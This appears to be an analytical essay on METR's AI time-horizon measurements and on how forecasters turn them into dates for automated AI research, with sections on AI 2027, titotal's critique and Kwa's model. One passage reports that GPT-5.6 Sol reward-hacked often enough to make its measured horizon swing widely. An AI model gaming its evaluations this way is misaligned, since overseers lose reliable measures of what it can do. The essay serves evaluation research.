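The RE-Bench tasks account for nearly all of the difference. They are optimisation tasks, in which the model must improve a measurable result as far as possible, and METR thinks Opus 4.6 is simply very good at that. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. The model's documentation also describes strong results on other optimisation problems from AI research.

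METR's explanation is probably right. The local research task gives it a little support, since a model that had memorised the public solutions should have solved it too. But most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer. New private optimisation tasks would be a much better test, because a model that relied on memorised solutions would do badly on them.

Even if no answers leaked, a handful of tasks of one type added nearly five hours to the most quoted AI measurement of early 2026. Dropping them doesn't necessarily give a better number. RE-Bench is the part of the suite closest to AI research, so someone forecasting the automation of AI research has a good reason to keep it, while someone interested in ordinary software work would learn more from the private tasks. The 80% horizons moved more than the 50% horizons in this check, and many recent models did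 somewhat worse without the public tasks.

### Counting cheats and choosing the software

How evaluators score runs can matter even more than which tasks they include. METR rescores runs in which it finds reward hacking, and this works well enough when a model rarely cheats. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

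No way of counting cheating runs is clearly correct. If METR counts a run as a failure, it gives no credit for work the model didn't do, but the model might have been able to do that work honestly. Counting the run as a success rewards the cheating. Leaving it out is fair only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't have solved, and it probably cheats more often when it is stuck.

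The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. The two larger figures also far exceed the longest task in the suite, which is at most 30 hours, so they depend on extrapolating the curve to task lengths METR never tested. METR did not consider the results robust. For anyone worried about AI systems that ignore their instructions, the frequency of the cheating is a more useful finding than any of the three horizons.

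The scaffold, or harness, can change a headline result just as much. ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had saturated the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. On the same day, ARC Prize published two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for like-for-like comparisons, and 99.9% with a harness with context-management features that OpenAI had designed. These features control what a model keeps from a long session, which matters in a puzzle with many moves because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

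Both scores are real, but they suit different purposes. A customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's software may reasonably care about the 99.9%. Someone comparing companies, or measuring how fast AI is improving, should use the 62.7%. ARC Prize had scored Claude Opus 5 at about 30% in July, so the best like-for-like score roughly doubled in six weeks. A chart that mixed harnesses would show it more than tripling.

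METR's own measurements have some of this problem too, because the scaffolds it chooses from include the companies' own coding products, Claude Code and Codex. This gives each model a fair chance to do its best, but some of the difference between two models' horizons may come from the scaffolds.

### Reanalysing the same results

"Replication" can mean several things, some much more reassuring than others. A reanalysis recalculates a result from the same runs, so it can catch arithmetic errors or a fragile assumption, but it can't reveal that the tasks were unrepresentative. Applying the same method to new tasks tests whether the choice of tasks mattered, though any fault in the method remains. The most convincing replication is a similar answer from another team using a different method, but it is often unclear whether both teams measured the same thing.

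METR publishes its code and data, which makes reanalysis easy. Outside statisticians have used them to produce very different estimates of individual horizons, but mostly the same long-run trend. In the original paper, METR also tested the trend by removing the tasks that take a person only a few seconds. The growth rate from 2023 to 2025 on the remaining tasks was within 11% of the rate for 2019 to 2025 on the full suite.

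METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic, which prompted the AI Futures Project's biggest revision, is much harder to reanalyze because Anthropic allowed METR to publish very little of the underlying data. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) could only have Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph of Anthropic's internal capabilities index in different ways. One version left out the trend lines, another kept only public models, and another kept only Anthropic's Opus models.

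METR read the graph as a 1.9-fold speed-up. dprkay thought the points looked more like a single jump when Anthropic developed its Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Some neighbouring points may also be two versions of the same model. They differ by 1.6 to 1.7 index points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year, so counting them as separate models would overstate the amount of evidence.

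The estimated speed-up also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that adding Anthropic's more recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Thezvi thinks these models rule out a single jump with no lasting change of pace, which someone could still argue for from the public models alone. Dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit the data.

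An acceleration at Anthropic looks likely, but its size is much less certain than "1.9" implies. METR concludes more broadly that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. Outside researchers can do little to narrow that interval, because Anthropic also redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. People who revised their forecasts because of this report relied on a measurement that other researchers can't yet repeat.

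### The same method on other tasks

METR's January 2026 suite was a partial replication. Of its 228 tasks, 155 came from the old suite, and 102 of those, nearly half of the new suite, were unchanged.

| Period of the trend | Doubling time, 2025 suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

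The two calculations in the top row agree partly because they use the same data for the three oldest models, which METR did not retest. For the period since 2023, where METR had new measurements, the estimated doubling time fell by a fifth. The new suite gave lower horizon estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

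The new doubling time is within the old confidence interval, but METR calls this a weak test because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and two thirds of the tasks in the new suite came from the old one. Growth was still exponential on the new suite, but the rate changed noticeably despite the overlap.

When METR changed the evaluation software but kept the new task suite, the results barely changed. The horizon for o3 was 116 minutes with one system and 119 with the other, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57. METR can closely reproduce its own measurements when the tasks stay the same, so most of the doubt is about the tasks.

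In July 2025 METR applied the time-horizon method to nine benchmarks from a wider range of fields. It found exponential growth outside its own suite too, but horizons were far shorter for visual computer use than for software and reasoning. METR's public page still describes the trends as similar across domains. That description is generous, because the doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months. Over a year, a horizon grows 28-fold at the fastest of these rates and about 60% at the slowest. The study is good evidence that exponential growth is common, but forecasters can't safely assume that one field's rate applies to another.

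### Other teams and other measures

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on cybersecurity tasks and has also measured their progress as a time horizon. In a May 2026 analysis, it found that the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend. Because the institute isn't part of METR, this evidence is more independent than most of the evidence for rapid growth. But hacking tasks, like programming tasks, usually have a clear test of success, so the result extends METR's finding to a neighbouring field more than to work in general. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizons, but it did so by reanalysing METR's measurements.

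The Epoch Capabilities Index, which comes from a different team and uses a different method, also showed faster progress from 2024. Its best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own") reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

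Epoch's index supports the claim of fast and fairly steady progress, but it can't confirm how quickly time horizons double. Naam cites a rule of thumb in which five points on the index correspond to one doubling. At that rate, fourteen points a year would mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, which is very close to METR's recent trend. Much of that agreement follows from the rule itself, which comes from models that METR had already measured and assumes that the two scales have moved together.

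A single score can't settle which model is best either. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra leads Epoch's overall index with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Astra has a record 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it has 164 and Fable 5.1 has 167. Since METR's suite is mostly software work, a forecaster who guessed time horizons from overall index scores could easily put Astra and Fable 5.1 in the wrong order.

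METR has also tried a different measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

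METR interviewed two leading contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind past improvements. Both approaches suggested that a person needs about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise when METR checked them carefully. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

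The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At the same hourly rate, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of a person's work, which is the same order of magnitude as recent time horizons. That could be a coincidence, because METR considers the human cost very uncertain and the test covers only one project, which volunteers had already optimised heavily. The newer models did better, as they do on METR's chart, but the test doesn't independently confirm any of their time horizons.

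### The November 2026 update

METR's largest attempt to extend its own result is a set of new measurements on a suite with much longer tasks, which Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026. In the full title of their post, they add that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Faisal, citing The Information, the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

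The original chart showed a doubling time of seven months. Press accounts gave it as four months, a figure from later analyses of more recent models, which makes the new figure of 3.6 months look like a slight acceleration. The new figure is about 110 days, between the 89 days METR found in January for models since 2024 and the 131 days for models since 2023. Differences of this size can easily come from the choice of tasks or starting year, so the new figure is best read as a sign that the fast trend has continued.

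We can also check the new result against what forecasters expected. METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February, and GPT-6 Astra came out seven months later. At four months per doubling, 12 hours grows to about 40, which is a work week. The forecasters who adopted a four-month doubling time in the spring therefore did well. But this test was easy to pass, because the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, and the same growth from those limits gives anything from about 17 hours to more than 220. The starting and final figures also came from two very different suites.

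Several task suites, outside reanalyses, the UK institute's cyber tests and Epoch's pooled benchmarks now support the finding of fast exponential growth on tasks that a program can check. Some of this evidence overlaps, but only an odd combination of errors could produce all of it without real growth. The exact horizon of any one model is much less well supported. No other team seems to have reproduced METR's figure for a particular model by timing its own people on its own comparable tasks, and METR's own figures for the same model have shifted by half or more when it changed the tasks.

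The November update also covered work that depends on judgment, on which AI did much worse. Models designed evaluations that METR's staff did not find useful, and Newsroom America reports that they did less well than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both skills matter for forecasts of automated AI research because a researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running and whether an argument is sound.

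Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated the best evaluation designs of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But Faisal's summary is that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. The two accounts may describe different tasks or standards, and a design can evidently clear METR's bar without being useful to its staff.

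The gap may close quickly or last for years. Nobody can calculate a doubling time from a one-year move from "clearly below" to "borderline above," however fast it sounds, because these labels have no unit. Each result also needs expert judges, who cost more than a scoring program and may disagree. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on them. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

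## Turning a measured trend into a date

A forecaster who accepts METR's trend, at least for tasks that a program can check, needs four inputs to get a date from it: the time horizon of today's best model, the doubling time, the horizon that would count as reaching the milestone, and the shape of future growth. METR measures the current horizon and past growth, but the forecaster has to choose the milestone horizon and the shape of future growth.

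If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant pace, the calculation is

time to milestone = T · log₂(M / H)

where H is today's horizon, M is the horizon that counts as the milestone, and T is the doubling time. The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from H to M.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a measured 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, would take 3.8 doublings. Some people have used a much longer threshold, 125 working years, for the AI Futures Project's automated coder. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 250,000 hours, or 14.3 doublings from 12 hours.

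| Doubling time | 12 hours to a working month | 12 hours to 125 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months (January 2027) | 42 months (August 2029) |
| 4 months | 15 months (May 2027) | 57 months (November 2030) |
| 7 months | 27 months (May 2028) | 100 months (June 2034) |

An error in one model's score usually moves the date by months, while an error in the slope or the milestone can move it by years. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was only 6 hours, every date in the table would be one doubling later, which is three to seven months. The ends of its published interval, 5.3 and 66 hours, are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 15 months at four months per doubling. But changing the doubling time from four months to seven delays the 125-year milestone by 43 months, and choosing 125 years as the milestone instead of one month adds 42 months at the four-month rate. METR's note on the method's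 limits also says the long-run slope, and the date when the trend reaches one month, matter more than any model's exact horizon.

A new record doesn't necessarily change the date either. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours was in line with four-month doublings, so a forecast based on them still puts a horizon of one working month at May 2027. A forecast that assumed seven-month doublings would have put the horizon at only 24 hours when Astra was released in September 2026. Restarting that forecast from 40 hours makes its date half a year earlier, November 2027, but the forecaster should probably reconsider the doubling time as well.

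### Choosing the horizon that counts

According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, METR has suggested that a horizon of tens of hours may be enough to automate much of AI research, and that one month may be enough for AI to do catastrophic harm to society. Forecasters have chosen very different thresholds. For the superhuman coder in the forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*, Jurkovic required an 80% horizon of 1.5 months, and Lifland required ten years. Lifland's threshold is 80 times longer, which makes the predicted date more than two years later if the horizon doubles every four months.

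Tens of hours looks too low as a threshold for AI that could replace human researchers. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is already that long, but models still do poorly at research work that depends on judgment. Longer thresholds are harder to test because nobody is sure what they mean. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes a person months involves other people. An AI with a three-year horizon might need ordinary feedback from a manager to finish a three-year project, or it might need no manager. According to METR's note, there is no right answer, because the suite has no tasks in which the AI talks to a person over several turns.

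*The "Length" of "Horizons"* makes the more basic objection that progress on simple, checkable tasks may tell us little about when AI will gain transformative abilities. It compares the extrapolation to forecasting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records. A defender in the comments replies that the trend is an empirical regularity, like the steady fall in language models' prediction error as they get bigger, and can be useful without a theory behind it. That is a good defence of extrapolating the horizon, but it doesn't help much with choosing the milestone, because nobody has observed an AI that fully automates research and measured its horizon.

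The milestone also needs to specify a success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours may have an 80% horizon of little more than one hour, so requiring 80% success adds about 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the four-month rate. Counting a specialist's hours instead of a newcomer's also delays the date. The gap between the two is probably smaller for month-long projects than for short tasks, because a newcomer has time to learn the code over a month.

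### Choosing which years to fit

Starting the fit to METR's January 2026 data in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens the doubling time from 131 days to 89 and brings the 125-year milestone forward by 20 months. Each fit also leaves a wide range of possible dates. For the trend since 2023, the 95% interval for the milestone is 50 to 76 months away.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, warns against treating the latest rate as permanent. Moore's law, the long-run doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, also had many periods of faster or slower growth. To forecast a distant milestone, he argues, we need the long-term rate, and we can't tell from a few recent models whether that rate has changed.

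The change of tasks made the trend somewhat steeper. On the old suite, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times as long as that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4, but on the new suite METR found it was 91 times as long. Since the models were released 32 months apart, the implied doubling time is 5.6 months on the old suite and 4.9 months on the new one.

But the horizon's growth had already sped up on the old tasks. On the old suite, the horizon has doubled about 1.9 times a year since 2019 and 3.3 times a year since 2024, compared with 4.1 times a year since 2024 on the new suite. So about two thirds of the apparent increase from 1.9 to 4.1 was there before METR changed the tasks.

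Shorter delays before release may explain some of the rest. OpenAI reportedly released GPT-4 seven months after finishing its pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from text, while xAI released Grok 3 after one month. The releases were 23 months apart, but the ends of pre-training were about 29 months apart. If ability depended only on pre-training, measuring by release date would make progress over that period look about a quarter faster than it was. That correction is probably too large, because companies keep improving models after pre-training and METR tests the released versions.

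A real acceleration also has a good explanation. Around 2024, AI companies began training models much more heavily to work as agents, which use tools and carry out many steps. METR suggested this as a cause in its original paper, but warned that it might be a one-time gain. The fast trend has lasted longer than a brief boost would, and horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months in METR's November 2026 update. Horizons doubled about nine times in the 34 months between the November 2023 version of GPT-4, at 3.6 minutes, and GPT-6 Astra, at a work week, although METR measured the two models on different suites. This is a good reason to use the recent rate for a milestone two or three doublings away, but much weaker support for using it for one that needs another 12.

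### Curves that fit the past and disagree about the future

The calculation so far assumes exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. The reanalysis that questioned METR's 80% horizons also tested this assumption. It fitted four curves to the relationship between models' ability and their release dates. The first, a straight line, gives a constant doubling time. A quadratic and a power law gave shorter and shorter doubling times, and the fourth curve levelled off.

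All four curves predicted the models' successes and failures about equally well. Each had a Brier score of 0.067, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual result. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. But the curve that levels off almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the others eventually reached any threshold. A METR researcher suggested that results going back to 2019 would rule out some of the curves. When the writer added the older models, the fits became slightly closer to one another, though no smooth curve handled the change of pace around 2024 very well.

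Switching between the two definitions of an 80% horizon moved the forecast date by only ten months. For the newest model in one comparison, the horizon was about 110 minutes on a task of average difficulty for its length and 5 minutes on a task picked at random. That gap is four and a half doublings, or 18 months at a constant rate of one doubling every four months. The writer then estimated when the 80% horizon would reach 125 years, giving equal weight to the quadratic and the power law. The average-task definition gave June 2030 and the random-task definition gave April 2031. The dates are this close because the last doublings on these curves are so quick.

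Titotal made the same point about the shape of the trend with METR's earlier data. He fitted two curves with three parameters each, and they fit the data almost equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other predicted a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible reason for trusting particular data, and read off when they would reach the two thresholds for a superhuman coder.

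| Story about future growth | 80% horizon of 1.5 months | 80% horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve, Jurkovic's settings | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast rate of 2024–2025 is permanent | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth has sped up gently since 2019 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
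| Progress soon levels off | Never | Never |

We can now check the earliest dates. In the spring of 2026, the longest 80% horizon on METR's chart was about four hours, far below 1.5 months, so the two fastest curves were wrong. Four hours is four doublings above the 15 minutes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached a little over a year before, which is close to what we would expect if the fast rate were permanent. This comparison is rough because the 80% horizons are imprecise. Later measurements can rule out extreme curves fairly quickly, but they are much less useful for distinguishing between moderate ones.

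### When each doubling takes less time

The most disputed choice in the *AI 2027* forecast was its superexponential curve, on which each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes *d* times as long as the last, then *n* doublings take

T(1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹) = T(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

When d is below 1, this total never exceeds T/(1 − d), however many doublings there are. With the forecast's values, T = 4.5 months and d = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. When d is 1, the curve is an ordinary exponential, and when d is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

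The table below applies the formula to the earlier example, with a starting horizon of 12 hours and a first doubling of four months.

| d | Months to a one-month horizon | Months to a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 13 | 31 |
| 0.92 | 14 | 35 |
| 1.00 | 15 | 57 |
| 1.05 | 16 | 81 |
| 1.10 | 17 | 117 |

The value of d barely affects a milestone that is four doublings away, but it moves the 125-year milestone by more than seven years.

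Titotal objected that *AI 2027*'s curve reaches infinity on the same date from any starting point. Even with a starting horizon of one nanosecond and a required horizon of a trillion years, the curve would get there before the end of 2029. *AI 2027* also assigned no uncertainty to the 10% figure, although it was one of the most important numbers in the model. Sharing a curve also made Jurkovic's and Lifland's disagreement about the milestone look minor. Before any allowance for AI speeding up research, the gap between their thresholds was 28 months on an exponential but only 8 months on their superexponential curve.

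The AI Futures Project answered in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) that the doubling speed should depend on AI's capability, not the date. If today's AI really had a nanosecond horizon, it would be much further back on the curve, where doublings take longer, so the forecaster should also lengthen the first doubling. This answer is reasonable for an imaginary world with much weaker AI, but it doesn't apply to an error in METR's measurements. If every measured horizon is twice the true one, the observed doubling time stays the same, and with d at 0.9 the forecast date for a 125-year horizon moves by less than a month. A headline about the current score should therefore hardly change a forecast of this type.

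The group gave two reasons for expecting growth to speed up. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. Second, later doublings should be easier because they depend more on skills that carry over from one long task to another. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly takes planning, breaking work into parts and correcting mistakes.

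Titotal doubts that the horizon has to become infinite. METR measures the share of tasks an AI completes, not whether it beats a person, so the horizon stays finite if success keeps falling on longer tasks. In their reply, the forecasters imagine human programmers sped up 100 times. Suppose a person has a 2% chance of finishing a very long task. A sped-up programmer could try it 100 times and keep a successful attempt, which raises the chance of success to 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. This stays above 80% at any task length where the 2% chance holds, assuming the attempts are independent and the programmer can recognise a success.

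The argument makes an extremely long or infinite horizon believable for a sufficiently advanced AI, but it doesn't show when growth starts to bend upwards. Lifland guessed from his programming experience that the effect would become substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. He also estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what his answers implied for the model. Those estimates suggested that the model's curve rose too steeply at short horizons.

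The most serious error titotal found was in the forecast's code. The forecast assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research 1.1-fold and would speed it up 8.5-fold by the time a superhuman coder arrived (with Lifland's settings). At the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of those two multipliers, √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. When titotal ran the faulty code backwards, it implied that AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of that speedup was 3% to 30%.

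Correcting this mistake delayed the median by nine months, a larger shift than halving Opus 4.6's score would cause. This correction and other fixes, many of them prompted by a second critic, Peter Johnson, together moved the median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid both critics $500 but said 2027 was still a serious possibility.

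Titotal also criticised how the group had presented new METR results. Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander had plotted them on a public graph and described them as consistent with *AI 2027*'s prediction, but the graph's curve was a rough illustration that did not come from the forecasting model. The group apologised for this and for a bug in the curve. It added that the model's central path was lower in 2025, so plotting that path would have made the results look like even stronger support. But the group conceded that the results were mostly evidence of fast doubling, which an ordinary exponential with a short doubling time would explain equally well.

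Titotal concluded that nobody should base life decisions on models like this. The group replied that people have to make such decisions anyway, and that a flawed model is better than intuition alone. Someone choosing whether to start law school, for example, is implicitly guessing whether AI will make the degree worthless. *The practical value of flawed models*, a third party's response, praises the technical criticism but finds titotal too confident in his philosophical conclusions. The group is right that people who avoid numbers still have to guess. Titotal's technical criticism still matters to anyone who uses the model, because its most influential number was a guess, and the simulations that produced the range of dates held that guess fixed.

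### The AI Futures Model and its most sensitive setting

The group's next model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), still uses METR's trend, but the horizon now depends on effective compute rather than simply on time. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If better software gets the same result from half the computing power, effective compute doubles.

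The model extends METR's trend to the horizon that the user thinks an automated coder needs. Growth slows if companies run short of chips, money, energy or staff. It speeds up as AI takes over more of the coding, because faster research improves the software and raises effective compute, which lengthens the horizon. The model runs many simulations with different settings to produce a range of dates. Separate stages cover the period after coding is automated, when AI also improves at choosing experiments.

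The "doubling difficulty growth factor" is d. Each doubling of the horizon needs d times as many orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute as the one before. The group's median estimate is 0.92. It rejected 0.7 partly because that value fits past measurements badly, but it chose 0.92 largely by intuition. The group says that only some of the model's settings rest on data. After adjusting the output for possible mistakes and shortages of training data, Lifland gave an 80% range for automated coding from mid-2027 to 2085.

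Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, found that changing only the parameter d can move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He got the later date by setting d to 1, which makes the horizon grow exponentially with effective compute. One of the model's authors made the same change with his own settings and got 2035, and a user of the public website got 2042. Setting d above 1 can make the date arbitrarily late.

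We can't yet determine the value of d from METR's data. If, for simplicity, d applies to calendar time, a value of 0.92 would shorten a doubling time of seven months to 3.3 months after nine doublings. That roughly matches what happened between 2023 and 2026, but so would a single switch from a slow exponential to a fast one around 2024.

The next year of results may not help much either. Starting from a doubling time of 3.6 months, four more doublings would take 14.4 months if d is 1 and 12.8 months if d is 0.92. That difference is less than two months, while a twofold error in a single model's horizon would shift the date by 3.6 months. By then the horizon would be around 640 hours, and to measure it METR would need tasks that take a person almost four months of full-time work.

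### Leaving time horizons out

Kwa's response was to build a model that doesn't use the time horizon. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the 33 settings of the AI Futures Model to 8. It forecasts the share of AI research work that AI can automate, *f*, from two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v(log(C · S) − log E))

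S is software efficiency, S′ is how fast it improves, C is computing power and L is human labour. As AI takes over a share f of tasks, people concentrate on the remaining share, 1 − f, so more people work on each remaining task. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and computing power help, and β determines how quickly further improvements get harder. In the other equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the work, v is how quickly automation rises as effective compute grows, and σ is the S-shaped function from METR's success curve.

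We can get a rough date from these equations by hand. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 AI could automate 25% to 50% of the work, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year, and computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year. Together, those growth rates multiply effective compute by 13 each year. Going from 37.5% automation, the midpoint, to 99% raises the odds f/(1 − f) from 0.6 to 99, a factor of 165. Under the S-shaped function, effective compute must then grow by a factor of 165^(1/v). Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so this would take between just under three years and 8.4 years, which puts the date between about the end of 2028 and mid-2034. This estimate leaves out the speed-up from automated research and the slower growth in computing power that Kwa expects after 2029.

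The median date in Kwa's full simulations is 2032. That date depends most on β and v, so he has replaced an uncertain assumption about time horizons with uncertain assumptions about how software improves and how quickly better AI takes over real work. He thinks researchers can measure these more directly, for example by testing how much faster people work with AI. That may be true eventually, but the current values are educated guesses, and he spent only about 15 hours building the model and writing it up. He also can't easily test the model on earlier years, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

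Kwa nevertheless thinks that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. His result shows that a forecast of the early 2030s doesn't require assuming that time horizons grow superexponentially. But he simplified the AI Futures Model to build his own and assumed similar growth in computing power, so the agreement between the two models is not independent confirmation. His exception for hitting a wall also covers much of what sceptics expect, including slower growth in computing power around 2030 and no new training methods to make up for it.

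## Deciding how far one result should move a belief

A new measurement rarely matches a forecast exactly, so the forecaster has to decide how much of the difference to believe. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability after new evidence, works with odds:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a result is if a belief is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that time horizons are on a fast trend and a 70% chance that they are on a slow one. A company then announces that its newest model has set a record. New models set records on either trend, so the announcement might have had a 95% chance on the fast trend and a 90% chance on the slow one. The likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, and the forecaster's 30% should rise to 31%. A result with a 60% chance on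 the fast trend and a 15% chance on the slow one has a likelihood ratio of 4, which would raise the 30% to 63%.

A spectacular result should hardly change a forecast if the forecaster already expected it. But few people write down what they expect, and almost any result can look predictable afterwards.

### A measurement twice as high as the trend

For a quantity like the time horizon, Bayes' rule gives a compromise between the prediction and the measurement. Suppose the trend predicts that the next model will have a 50% horizon of 8 hours, and METR measures 16 hours, one doubling higher. Models scatter around the trend, so the prediction has a standard deviation of, say, 0.7 doublings. The measurement has the same standard deviation because of noise. If both errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the best estimate is

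prediction + w × (measurement − prediction)

w = (SD of prediction)² / ((SD of prediction)² + (SD of measurement)²)

The two standard deviations are equal, so w is one half. The best estimate is half a doubling above 8 hours, or about 11 hours. At four months per doubling, that puts the model two months ahead of the trend. The estimate still has a standard deviation of about 0.5 doublings, so there is roughly a one in six chance that the model isn't ahead.

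Statisticians call this shrinkage, because the estimate shrinks from the measured value towards the prior one. The noisier the measurement, the more the estimate should shrink. The published interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. With that much noise, a reading of 16 hours would justify an estimate of only about 10 hours.

One such reading is also weak evidence about the speed of the trend. A trend that doubles every four months takes a little over nine months to get one doubling ahead of a trend that doubles every seven. Suppose the slow trend then predicts 8 hours, the fast one predicts 16, and the measurement is exactly 16. With the same errors as before, the likelihood ratio is about 1.7 in favor of the fast trend, so a forecaster who had been evenly split should give it about 62%.

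### When five benchmarks are worth little more than one

Averaging several results reduces noise only if their errors are at least partly independent. If *n* results are equally noisy and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, they are worth as much as this number of independent results:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five results with errors that correlate at 0.8 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent results. More benchmarks hardly help, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.25. In the earlier example, five independent tests that averaged 16 hours would raise the best estimate from 11 hours to about 14, while five with correlated errors would raise it to less than 12.

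The correlation here is between the benchmarks' *errors*. Scores on different benchmarks also rise together because models improve, and that is no reason to discount them. Nobody can calculate the error correlation directly without knowing models' true ability, so 0.8 is only an illustration. But there is good reason to expect a high value, because most benchmarks use tasks that a program can check, and AI companies train their models on similar tasks. Some measures also share a design. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi explains that Anthropic's internal index is a modified copy of the Epoch Capabilities Index with some private benchmarks added.

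The people who interpret the results aren't fully independent either. Jurkovic, who co-wrote the forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*, is one of eleven contributors to the November capability update by Kinniment and colleagues. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the field as a small world where Cotra, of METR, is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board.

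### Which results reach us

The highest of several noisy measurements is probably too high. Suppose five companies release equally good models, and METR measures each with an independent error of 0.7 doublings. The best score will on average be 0.8 doublings above the truth, which inflates the horizon by about 75%. METR gives every model the same tasks, so much of its error is common to all five. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the top model's measured horizon would be about 30% too long compared with the others. A chart of record-holders has this bias, which grows as companies release more models.

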